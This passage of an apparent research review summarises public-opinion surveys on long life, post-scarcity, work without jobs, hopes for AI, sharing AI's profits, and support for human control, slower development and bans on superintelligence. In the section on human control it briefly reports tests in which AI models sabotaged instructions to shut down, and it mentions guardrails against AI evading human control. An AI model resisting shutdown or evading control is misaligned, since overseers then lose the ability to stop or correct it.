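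A lot of people seem willing to accept immortality, but when they name an age themselves, they rarely choose an extreme one. The median ideal lifespan in Pew's 2013 survey was 90, and Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025) found almost the same typical answer among 8,750 adults. The Faraday Institute's *Science & Religion* (2022) notes that only 4% of respondents to Pew's 2013 survey wanted to live beyond 120 and 1% forever.

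In Pew's 2013 survey, 41% thought treatments that let people live to 120 would be good for society, and 38% would want them personally. Because these figures are close, the gap between leogao's 66% and 35% probably comes more from the attractive offer in the first question and the words "top priority" in the second than from a general conflict between what people want for themselves and what they think is good for society. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents expected only wealthy people to have access to the treatments, and about as many thought longer lives would strain natural resources.

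*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey that asked 198 British people to choose between whole populations, and 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. When the smaller population lived to 200, support for it dropped to 52%. In such a small sample, 52% is not a clear majority, but the drop suggests that people see less value in extra years once everyone already has plenty.

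### Cryonics, intelligence and appearance

Cryonics means preserving a dead person's body at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. When leogao asked about it, 27% were in favour of being preserved and 46% were opposed, even though the question said they could be revived after a few decades and then live forever. The outcome is much the same as in the first question, but people must die first, leave everyone they know and trust strangers to wake them. A developer who looked only at the outcome people chose would miss how much they care about how it is achieved.

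Making everyone more intelligent was more popular, with 42% in favour and 19% against. Space colonisation had 37% support and 16% opposition. Many respondents were undecided about both, which is reasonable for people who may never have thought about the question.

The least popular idea was a cheap, painless and safe way to change one's appearance at will, which 23% favoured and 37% opposed. To see whether the wording had put people off, leogao tried one version about looking like a celebrity and another that mentioned only height, body type and facial features. The results were within a percentage point of each other. People might want this ability for themselves but oppose it for everyone, because it could make it easier to impersonate others or escape responsibility for a crime. They might also consider it vain.

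### Three versions of abundance

The result that puzzled leogao most was about *post-scarcity*, a state in which everyone can have a high standard of living without having to work. The first question was whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, while robots did everything people didn't want to do. Only 51% were in favour. Thinking that the robots might have reminded people of losing their jobs, leogao replaced them with magic and specified that the goods came from nowhere and belonged to nobody else, but support fell. In the third version, leogao dropped both the magic and the freedom from work, and asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation.

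| Version | In favour | Opposed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of work, with robots doing the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Abundance by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ten times the income for everyone | 39% | 19% | 42% |

These differences are probably not all noise, since chance alone would rarely produce the 13-point gap in support between the first two versions, even with only 200 people per version. Removing the robots lowered support, which also counts against leogao's idea that they were the problem.

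One possible explanation is that respondents dismiss free abundance because they don't believe the offer. In surveys on life extension, belief and approval go together. In Pew's 2013 survey, 38% of those who thought living to 120 would be good for society expected the average person to do so by 2050, compared with 16% of those who thought it would be bad. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, supporters of life extension rated it about twice as likely as students and online workers did, and more than twice as ethical. But people may also believe in things because they like them. And disbelief can't be the full explanation, because two-thirds of leogao's respondents said yes to living forever in perfect health, which is no easier to believe in than magic.

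Another possible explanation is that people find meaning in work. This could account for why people rated the first version, with robots, more favorably than the one with magic. The first version stressed that people could go on working at whatever they liked, while magic might seem to make their efforts pointless. But it doesn't explain the third version well, because a teacher who earned ten times as much could keep teaching, and only 39% thought this would be good.

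Fear of side effects fits the third version better. People may suspect that if everyone gets a pay rise, prices will go up and nobody will be better off. The question ruled this out by adjusting for inflation, but that technical point is easy to overlook. This suspicion would help explain why 42% neither supported nor opposed the idea. Others might worry that easy money would make people lazy, or that someone would take more than their share. People may also care about earning more than their neighbours, which a rise for everyone can't give them.

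An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to questions that differ in only one respect. To test disbelief, researchers would offer some people something equally impossible but with no obvious drawback, such as every sick child recovering overnight. If a large share refused that too, they would be rejecting the hypothetical rather than abundance. To test the meaning of work, researchers would keep income the same and vary whether jobs still exist, then check whether people who love their jobs react most strongly. To test concern about side effects, they would tell one group that prices stay the same and everyone remains busy. They would offer another group the tenfold income for themselves alone. If nearly everyone accepted, that would rule out a general dislike of wealth, but it wouldn't show whether people objected to tenfold incomes for all because they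 worried about prices or about status. Asking people to explain their answers would help distinguish the two.

### Life without paid work

Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the chance to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did. Most respondents thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. They also preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a research review, cites a poll in which 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

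People respond differently when asked about giving up their own job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. He asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs, in steps up to 120% of their salary. Although 81% were satisfied with their jobs, most would leave if guaranteed their full salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120%, and this share varied little with income.

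Jacobs also sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. About a third valued the work itself, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of other people and 17% status. The median worker who valued the work itself would leave for 80% of salary, compared with 70% for those who worked for the money. People motivated by status would leave for only 60%, which makes more sense given that more than half of them would start a business, look for another job or do other formal work. Most of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or care for others, while 79% of those who worked for the money would choose leisure or travel.

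These findings can all be true together. Someone who accepts Jacobs's offer gives up one job while everyone else keeps theirs, and can go back to work if life at home gets dull. In Blue Rose's scenario, there is hardly any paid work to go back to. The office manager might leave tomorrow on full pay to look after her father and still not want her children to grow up in a world without jobs. A survey with only one of these questions would miss one of those wishes.

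A Fortune (2026) commentary on a Milken–Harris poll says workers want help through the AI transition, "not a check to sit it out", and lists wage insurance among the proposals they support. Attitudes to work also vary by country. *The UK is moving beyond putting a high value on working* cites King's College London figures showing that 43% of people in Britain thought it would be good if work became less important, compared with 29% in the United States and 21% in Norway.

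People may also be wrong about how they would feel without work. According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, losing a job involuntarily damages life satisfaction and health, although day-to-day mood often stays stable. But unemployed people's wellbeing can improve when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. One likely reason is that nobody expects retired people to have a job. If so, some of the misery of unemployment comes from being out of work while others aren't, and it might fade if hardly anyone worked. This may not hold for a generation that never worked, because retirees usually have a career to look back on.

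### Asking about superintelligence directly

Most of these questions don't mention AI. leogao asked about living forever, cryonics, intelligence and appearance without saying what would make them possible, and the first abundance question mentioned only robots. Blue Rose Research did name AI, as did Cave and colleagues when they asked British people about living forever. Wanting a long life therefore doesn't necessarily mean wanting the AI that might provide it, and three-quarters of leogao's respondents thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea.

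The physicist Max Tegmark ran an early survey on both superintelligence and the future people want, to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. He also asked what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents also chose among 12 scenarios for society, some with superintelligence and some without.

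The respondents selected themselves, so the answers can't show what the public wanted in 2017. The web page also showed visitors the results so far before inviting them to take part, which could have influenced their answers. But asking people to choose between scenarios for a whole society was a good idea, because it makes them decide what they would give up. In separate polls, someone can favour a long life and free time and oppose superintelligence without considering whether they could have all three.

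## What people want AI to do for society

The Anthropic Public Record, a national survey that Anthropic plans to repeat, is one of the largest sources on what people hope AI will do for everyone. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over, with separate samples for every state, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. The top hope was curing disease (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier in general tied for third at 23%.

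Medicine is the closest thing Americans have to a shared priority for AI, and their other hopes vary widely. If people had picked their three hopes at random from the list of 17, about 18% would have chosen each one. Nearly three times that share chose curing disease and twice that share chose helping people with disabilities, but progress and an easier life were each only slightly above 18%. With three picks per person, the shares could total at most 300%. The top four hopes made up 130 of those percentage points, so the other 13 averaged at most 13% each.

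People also rate medicine highly when they don't have to choose between areas. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll, 1,690 American adults rated how excited they were about AI's benefits in six areas. Some 61% were at least somewhat excited about scientific research and 57% about health care, compared with 47% for climate and the environment and 46% for education.

### Problems, access and gains

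People have three kinds of wishes for what AI could do for society. The first is to solve shared problems, such as by finding a cure for the office manager's father or slowing climate change. The second is to widen access to something good. If the office manager lives in a town with no specialist, she may want AI to give people there the medical advice that people in cities already get. The third is to change who gains from AI. She may want a shorter working week at full pay, or a dividend from AI companies' profits.

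Some popular wishes fit more than one kind. Helping people with disabilities, for example, can mean a treatment that restores sight, which solves a problem, or software that describes photographs to blind people, which widens access.

Which kind people mention depends on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports an online survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, most of them under 35. When asked what would make AI truly useful to their community, respondents gave three answers that tied at 21%: creating and protecting jobs, making health care accessible, and improving education. The health care and education answers are about access, while the jobs answer is about who gains. Asking about communities steers people towards clinics, schools and jobs, and away from advances they wouldn't expect their own community to produce, such as a cure for cancer.

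### Hopes in people's own words

Participants in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* wrote their hopes on one card and their fears on another. The most frequent hope was for advances in social services such as medicine, where people wanted cures, better diagnoses and treatments tailored to the patient. The next was for AI to take over repetitive tasks, with 65 mentions. But the most frequent theme overall was the fear that AI would reduce employment, which came up 144 times, nearly twice as often as the top hope. One participant thought companies would prefer AI because it needs no health insurance or time off.

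Someone who wants AI not to take people's jobs will probably list job loss as a fear rather than list job security as a hope. Counting only hopes would therefore understate people's concern about who gains from AI.

The researchers also collected hopes and fears from *Time* magazine's interviews with 100 influential people in AI. The interviewees most often hoped for innovation in various industries, which had 10 mentions, while health care and other social services had 7. This is weak evidence that insiders care less about medicine than the public does, because the numbers are small and the magazine tailored its questions to each person's achievements.

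Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 to rate AI's benefits for society. A quarter rated them high or very high, and Pew asked 687 of these people for their main reason. Of this group, 41% mentioned efficiency, such as doing tasks better or having more time, and 13% mentioned health, medicine or scientific research. Economic benefits came up in 3% of answers, as did help for people in need or better accessibility. Among people who rated AI's risks as high, 9% gave job loss as their main reason and 2% gave inequality.

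Pew asked people for their main reason for a rating, not for all their hopes, so its 13% figure for curing disease doesn't measure how many Americans care about AI doing that. Still, hardly anyone mentioned the distribution of AI's gains unprompted.

### What access means in three countries

In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues report on workshops they held in July and August 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan. Participants first tried out AI tools that generate text and images. Each small group then picked education, public services or the arts, and worked out what might happen if AI became established there. The groups voted on which consequences to discuss, agreed on a goal, and worked backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

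Ten of the 14 groups picked education, including all five in Nigeria. Every group could have designed a future without AI, but none did. This isn't surprising, since the participants had volunteered for a workshop about AI and most already had a good opinion of it.

In all three countries, the main theme was using AI to make knowledge, public services or art accessible to everyone. The groups saw different obstacles to this. Nigerian participants talked about the price of AI tools, poor internet connections and the cost of bringing AI into schools. One group listed "those that don't have data to access AI" among the people who would lose out. German and Japanese participants were more concerned about whether users would have the skills to use AI well. Japanese groups worried particularly about inequality between people who could use it and people who couldn't, such as older people with little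 technical knowledge.

The contrast is one of emphasis, because German groups also mentioned affordability and equipment, and Nigerian groups also wanted teachers to have the right skills. But it matters to anyone trying to make AI more accessible. A developer told only to "make AI accessible" might offer a free online course. That would help a retired person in Osaka who has a fast connection but doesn't know what to type, but it would do little for a student in Nigeria who has run out of mobile data.

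The groups' goals also differed. Japanese and German participants wanted AI to adapt lessons to each learner. Nigerian participants wanted AI to help students and teachers get better results from the existing school system despite its limitations. None of the three workshop topics was about work, tax or income, so participants had little reason to discuss who should profit from AI.

### Tasks people would keep for themselves

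People can want AI to improve medicine or government without wanting it to do every job in them. Pew asked how much of a role AI should play in ten areas, and asked half of its sample about each area.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
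| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

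Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed these results in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. She thinks people are open to AI in data-heavy work, such as medicine, science and finance, but want to keep it out of deeply personal matters, such as faith and love. This fits most of the table, but people also resist AI governing a country or choosing a jury, which aren't personal in the same way. They may also object to AI having authority over them. They are more relaxed about AI identifying suspects, perhaps because a suspect can still expect a trial before humans.

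The verbs in Pew's questions may also have affected the answers. People accepted AI in areas that involved forecasting, searching, developing and identifying, which all produce something for a person to check, and most firmly rejected it in areas that involved selecting, judging, advising and making decisions. Wiblin wasn't sure whether people objected to AI helping officials at all or only to AI having the final say, and Pew's wording leaves this unclear. Far fewer people might have objected if Pew had asked about AI "searching for waste in the national budget".

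Even within medicine, people want AI for some tasks, such as developing drugs, more than for others, such as recommending treatments. About two-thirds wanted it to play some role in developing medicines. But when Pew asked people to imagine later learning that AI had recommended a promising treatment their doctor had given them, 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them and 13% said they would feel better.

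Doubts about AI's ability explain only part of this. In the Anthropic Public Record, 75% of people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. People were more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did well, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even on the tasks they thought it did best.

### Sharing the gains

Few people bring up redistribution themselves, but large majorities support it when pollsters suggest it. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that 65% thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. Support was about 80% among people aged 25 to 44.

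In June 2026, Verasight tested a much more drastic proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders. It asked 849 people whether they supported a law making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", attributing the idea only to "a Senator", and 69% did. Another 841 people got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the law. The difference is about as large as chance alone could produce. But Republicans seem to have reacted more strongly to the name. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of them supported the anonymous version and 48% the one with Sanders's name.

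The 69% is weaker evidence of support than it looks. Only 21% supported the transfer strongly, and the question had no "don't know" option. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders's bill would give the government voting shares and seats on company boards, and would spend the fund's income on cash payments and public goods. The question mentioned none of this. Some respondents might have liked the payments, and others might have objected to officials sitting on OpenAI's board.

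Support looks lower when people have to pick the policies they want from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave 1,000 adults seven options and told them to tick every one they would ask politicians to adopt. The most popular, at 40%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to fund "an AI dividend payment to all Americans". Free retraining got 37% and easier access to unemployment benefits 36%, while 9% wanted politicians to do nothing. A tax is milder than taking half a company's stock, yet it got much less support, probably because leaving a box blank is easier than opposing a policy. Perhaps four in ten Americans would ask for a policy of this kind, and another three in ten would accept one.

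Support for taxing AI companies also depends on what the money is for. In a Data for Progress poll, 74% of voters supported such a tax to train displaced workers, 70% to expand unemployment insurance and 59% to fund a universal basic income. This suggests that people would rather help those who lose their jobs than pay everybody. But in Just Capital's poll, nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The exception was the youngest group, which leaned towards public ownership, worker retraining and AI safety.

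Outside the United States, the best evidence is the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. It described two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. The guaranteed job got 52% and the guaranteed income 39%, though choosing the job didn't mean wanting to work as much as people do now, since it came with shorter hours. People in wealthier regions preferred less work to more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa leaned heavily towards higher earnings.

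When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of respondents chose the answer that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data that companies used in training. People who see AI as built on shared knowledge have a reason to want a permanent share of its profits, whereas compensation for lost jobs could end once displaced workers found new ones.

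### Whether support survives a cost

Every American proposal above would make AI companies pay, and none of the questions mentioned a cost to the respondent, though there could be one. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* mentions two objections that Verasight's stock question left out: that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment. Many pension funds also own shares in AI companies, so some people who said yes would be giving away part of their own savings. Schena (2026) warns that creating such a fund would involve many hard choices.

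AI could make programmes for displaced workers harder to fund. The Fortune commentary on the Milken–Harris poll points out that the US government gets more of its revenue from labour income than from capital income. If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, tax receipts could fall just when more people need help.

One poll, reported by Gizmodo, came closer to presenting a trade-off. Respondents chose between government help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for tech companies to keep America ahead of other countries. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, including 67% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 50% of Trump voters. Those respondents accepted a possible loss of American leadership in AI. But the test wasn't fair, because the option about tech companies included a warning that they might profit while eliminating jobs, and the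 option about workers included no warning.

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked people about trade-offs in how an AI wealth fund should work. For example, 65% wanted to start where need was greatest, even if payments took longer to arrive. This shows some willingness to accept drawbacks, although most respondents would probably not be the ones waiting.

In Pew's 2003 test on Iraq, support for military action fell by 25 points when the question mentioned casualties. The same drop would cut support for the stock transfer from 69% to 44%, though it could be much smaller because the transfer puts money at risk rather than lives. Verasight could test this by randomly telling some respondents that the transfer might reduce their pension, others that it might delay new medicines, and the rest nothing. The version about medicines would be especially interesting because it would make people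 weigh the most popular hope for AI against one of the most popular ways to share its profits.

### Who should be in charge of it

Any plan to share AI's gains needs someone to collect and distribute the money, and most people don't trust the obvious candidates. In the Anthropic Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 19% trusted state and local government, and 20% each trusted the federal government and international bodies. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

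Even so, 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans. Anthropic also asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas. Majorities wanted it to have more than a minimal role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), while 49% wanted this for liability for harm.

People also chose up to three things that would best ensure AI develops in humanity's interest. The most common choice was making AI companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%) and independent watchdogs with real power (29%). Liability may appeal to people who trust neither companies nor politicians, because an injured person can already go to court without waiting for a regulator. It also determines who pays when AI goes wrong. In *The Hall of AI Fears and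 Hopes*, one participant feared that "us healthcare workers will be liable" for AI's mistakes.

People who use AI heavily also want the government involved, so inexperience with AI doesn't explain the demand. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, but 74% of them wanted government involvement.

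Trust in institutions varies a lot between countries. In the Nigerian workshops, 93% of participants had little or no trust in their government, and 72% trusted the companies developing AI to make it safe, more than trusted any other institution. Participants in Germany and Japan most often trusted an international safety institute run by experts. These were small groups of volunteers, but people in Nigeria and Germany would probably have different objections to a plan that relies on the state to share AI's gains.

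Distrust might also explain an odd result in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver help, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them, and 56% of respondents did distrust their government. A simpler explanation is that the first question was about a community and the second was about a global fund. A town can run a free clinic, but people may not want a global fund to run one, and sending money is the obvious way for a distant fund to help.

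### How much people want to change

The most popular hope for AI, a cure for cancer, would leave the tax system, the ownership of companies and the working week as they are, unlike a law transferring half of AI companies' stock to the public. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, 9.4% mainly wanted societal transformation. That category included curing disease as well as ending poverty, so even fewer may have wanted to change any institution.

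Wishes for access fall in between. The Nigerian groups mostly hoped AI would help students learn despite their schools' problems, which would work around the schools without reforming them. Free health care for everyone is a bigger change, because someone has to pay for it and run it.

Policies that change who gains from AI can also be conservative. A job guarantee would require an enormous government programme, but many of the people who want one are trying to keep a life in which work gives them purpose and company. The stock transfer would make the public half-owners of the AI industry, but it would leave the companies in business and give every citizen a reason to want them to profit.

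Americans seem more willing to accept reform than to ask for it. They put cures first when they have to choose, rarely mention inequality unprompted, and support taxes and public funds when a pollster proposes them and other people would pay. They may also come to want reform later, when they need it themselves. If AI finds a drug for the office manager's father and his insurer refuses to pay for it, she will want the insurance system to change too, even if she told the pollster only that she hoped for a cure.

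## Human control, slower development and bans

Curing disease is Americans' top hope for AI, but nearly two-thirds of them also think AI is developing too fast. That could mean they want companies to take more care, take more time or stop altogether. Discussions of these polls often merge four demands:

- *Human control*: people should always be able to overrule an AI or switch it off.
- *Slower development*: companies should take longer to build more capable AI.
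- *A conditional ban*: nobody should build superintelligence until its developers have shown that it is safe.
- *A permanent ban*: nobody should ever build superintelligence.

The office manager could want human control, slower development or a ban without wanting the other two. She might want her father's doctor to be able to overrule any AI, but want AI to develop new drugs as fast as it can. Or she might welcome rapid progress until AI is as good as her father's specialists, and then want it to stop permanently.

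A pause can count as slower development or as a conditional ban, depending on what ends it. A six-month pause only delays development, but one that lasts until developers prove their systems safe could continue indefinitely.

### Human control

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The sample was 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel.

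But respondents could call any number of aims important. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about as many people gave the same rating to protecting workers. Most also gave it to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% rated both highly. The poll can't show which they would choose if a safety check delayed a new product.

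People may also understand "human control" differently. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots come back and kill everybody. Someone else might think of a benefits office where an official, rather than a computer, decides who gets paid.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, and 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question left out how the switch would work. The switch could disable the specialised chips that AI runs on, cut off users' access to a model or turn off the power at a data centre.

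The institute cites tests in which AI models sabotaged instructions to shut down, and it notes that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem. If "guaranteed" is taken literally, the 86% were asking companies not to run their most powerful systems until someone solves it. Most of them probably just thought that people should be able to turn off a dangerous AI.

People also disagree about which humans should control AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to do a good job on AI, a larger share than either party received on its own.

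### Slower development

AP-NORC also asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, and 64% of respondents thought it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% to 54%).

Seven months earlier, Pew had asked a similar question but also offered "not sure" as an answer. In *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Pew Research Center reported that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, but 35% chose one of the other two speeds in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 21% in Pew's. This suggests that people without a view mostly say the pace is fine when they have to answer, and that people who say "too fast" usually do hold that view.

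An online Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 had a slightly higher figure, 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). None of these three polls came from a group that campaigns on AI, so a sponsor's bias is unlikely to have produced the majority.

When Anthropic asked Americans to choose up to three ways of making sure AI develops in humanity's interest, 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 44% chose putting safety before growth. The two surveys took place almost a year apart, but many people who think AI is moving too fast seem to prefer trying other remedies before slowing it down.

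The main finding of CBS News' September 2026 poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for anyone who holds these views, because it allows scientific advances to continue while giving people more time to deal with the dangers.

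Campaigners sometimes present other views as a wish to slow AI development. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants stronger AI regulation, writes in a heading that 80% of voters in the December Fox News poll want to "go slow". But those voters favoured a careful approach, which most AI companies would say they already take.

### Conditional and permanent bans

The best-known survey about banning superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute by text message and online panel. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would work independently and match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which was close to what other studies call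 superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that 64% of respondents wanted companies either to hold off on superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. The full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% wanted a permanent ban, so about 34% wanted a conditional one. For expert-level AI, 17% wanted a permanent ban and 40% a conditional one. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as fast as possible.

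So a majority opposed building superhuman AI now, but there was no majority for banning it forever. People who wanted a permanent ban would presumably prefer a conditional ban to none, so it is fair to count them as supporters of a conditional ban. But it would be wrong to say that 64% want a permanent ban.

The description may have pushed people towards caution, because it said that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. But it was reasonably balanced about the stakes, saying that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". Other polls also suggest that the institute's wording didn't create the reluctance. For example, only 6% of leogao's respondents thought building superintelligence was a good idea.

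The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows how much people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The survey used three questions, each giving a choice between two of the same three policies. Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections, including against AI evading human control. Under a "ban", it would be illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved it safe.

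| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

A campaigner could use this survey to report that 63% of voters support a ban, and an AI company could use it to report that 21% do, but both would be leaving out the other option. The ban was conditional, although the word "ban" may have made it sound permanent. The guardrails were attractive because they were presented as a way to stop AI from evading human control without anyone having to give up new AI. Whether companies can achieve this is one of the main questions in AI safety.

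In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. At least 48% of respondents must have agreed with this and also preferred guardrails to the ban. These respondents may have had good reasons, since the ban covered any improvement on today's systems, including systems far less capable than a human. But some may have agreed with a cautious-sounding statement and then rejected a similar policy once they saw an easier option.

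The next table compares the evidence for each demand.

| Demand | Survey | What the question offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Labow, for AP-NORC | Rate the importance of keeping AI under human control | About 80% |
| Human control | AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree with a guaranteed off switch | 86% |
| Slower development | Labow, for AP-NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast |
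| Slower development | Pew Research Center | The same, with "not sure" | 63% too fast |
| Conditional ban | AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that AI smarter than humans should wait until companies can control it | 82% |
| Conditional ban | AI Policy Institute | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until proven safe, or guardrails | 21% |
| Conditional or permanent ban | Future of Life Institute | Several positions on developing superhuman AI | 64% |
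| Permanent ban | Future of Life Institute | The same question | 30% |

Polls by organisations with no stake in AI policy have found support for human control and slower development. The figures on bans all come from groups that campaign on AI risk, so it would be especially useful for a neutral pollster to repeat those questions.

### How many people bring up losing control

Few people mention losing control of AI unless asked about it. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 6.7% raised existential risk, the category that included AI becoming uncontrollable.

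More people express concern about losing control of AI when the question is more leading. Anthropic's national survey included AI "going rogue" in a list of 20 harms. At least a quarter of respondents worried about each harm, but only job loss, dependence on AI and misinformation worried more than half, so between 25% and 50% worried about AI going rogue. The Future of Life Institute asked directly whether the chance of superhuman AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said it was. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed.

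The last question is the easiest to agree with. It presents the risk as a fact and also asks Congress to act, so someone who doubts the risk but would like Congress to pay attention might say yes. The surveys also had different respondents. Claude users chose to use AI, and Anthropic found that Americans who use AI every day at work and at home were much less likely to want it slowed or stopped.

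The 6.7% probably understates how many Claude users care about control. A separate category, autonomy, covered 21.9% of interviewees and included AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive and people having to use AI against their will. Because one person could be in both categories, between 21.9% and 28.6% raised at least one of them. One Japanese student felt that Claude was deciding where to draw the line between the two of them, a concern that the ability to shut down AI systems would do little to address.

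People can also want protection from something they rarely think about. Few drivers would mention brake failure if asked what worries them about cars, but nearly all of them want working brakes. So the low unprompted figure is good evidence that most people rarely think about losing control of AI, but it does little to show that they would accept the risk.

Almost all the polls on limits are American. Anthropic also interviewed people in other countries, and concern about autonomy ranked near the top in virtually every region. People in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia were less likely to raise abstract concerns such as existential risk, and talked more about unreliable answers and jobs. In North America, 18% of interviewees worried about weak laws and oversight, compared with 12% in East Asia. These interviews don't show what people in those regions think of a ban, because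 nobody asked them about one. In the earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues, 45% were concerned by the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people, but that was also a prompted answer.

### Firm limits or weak opinions?

These results could mean that the public wants firm limits on AI and politicians are ignoring it, or that people have hardly thought about superintelligence and give whichever answer sounds responsible. If the second reading is right, answers should change a lot with the wording, support for limits should fall sharply when the question mentions a drawback, and results should shift from one poll to the next.

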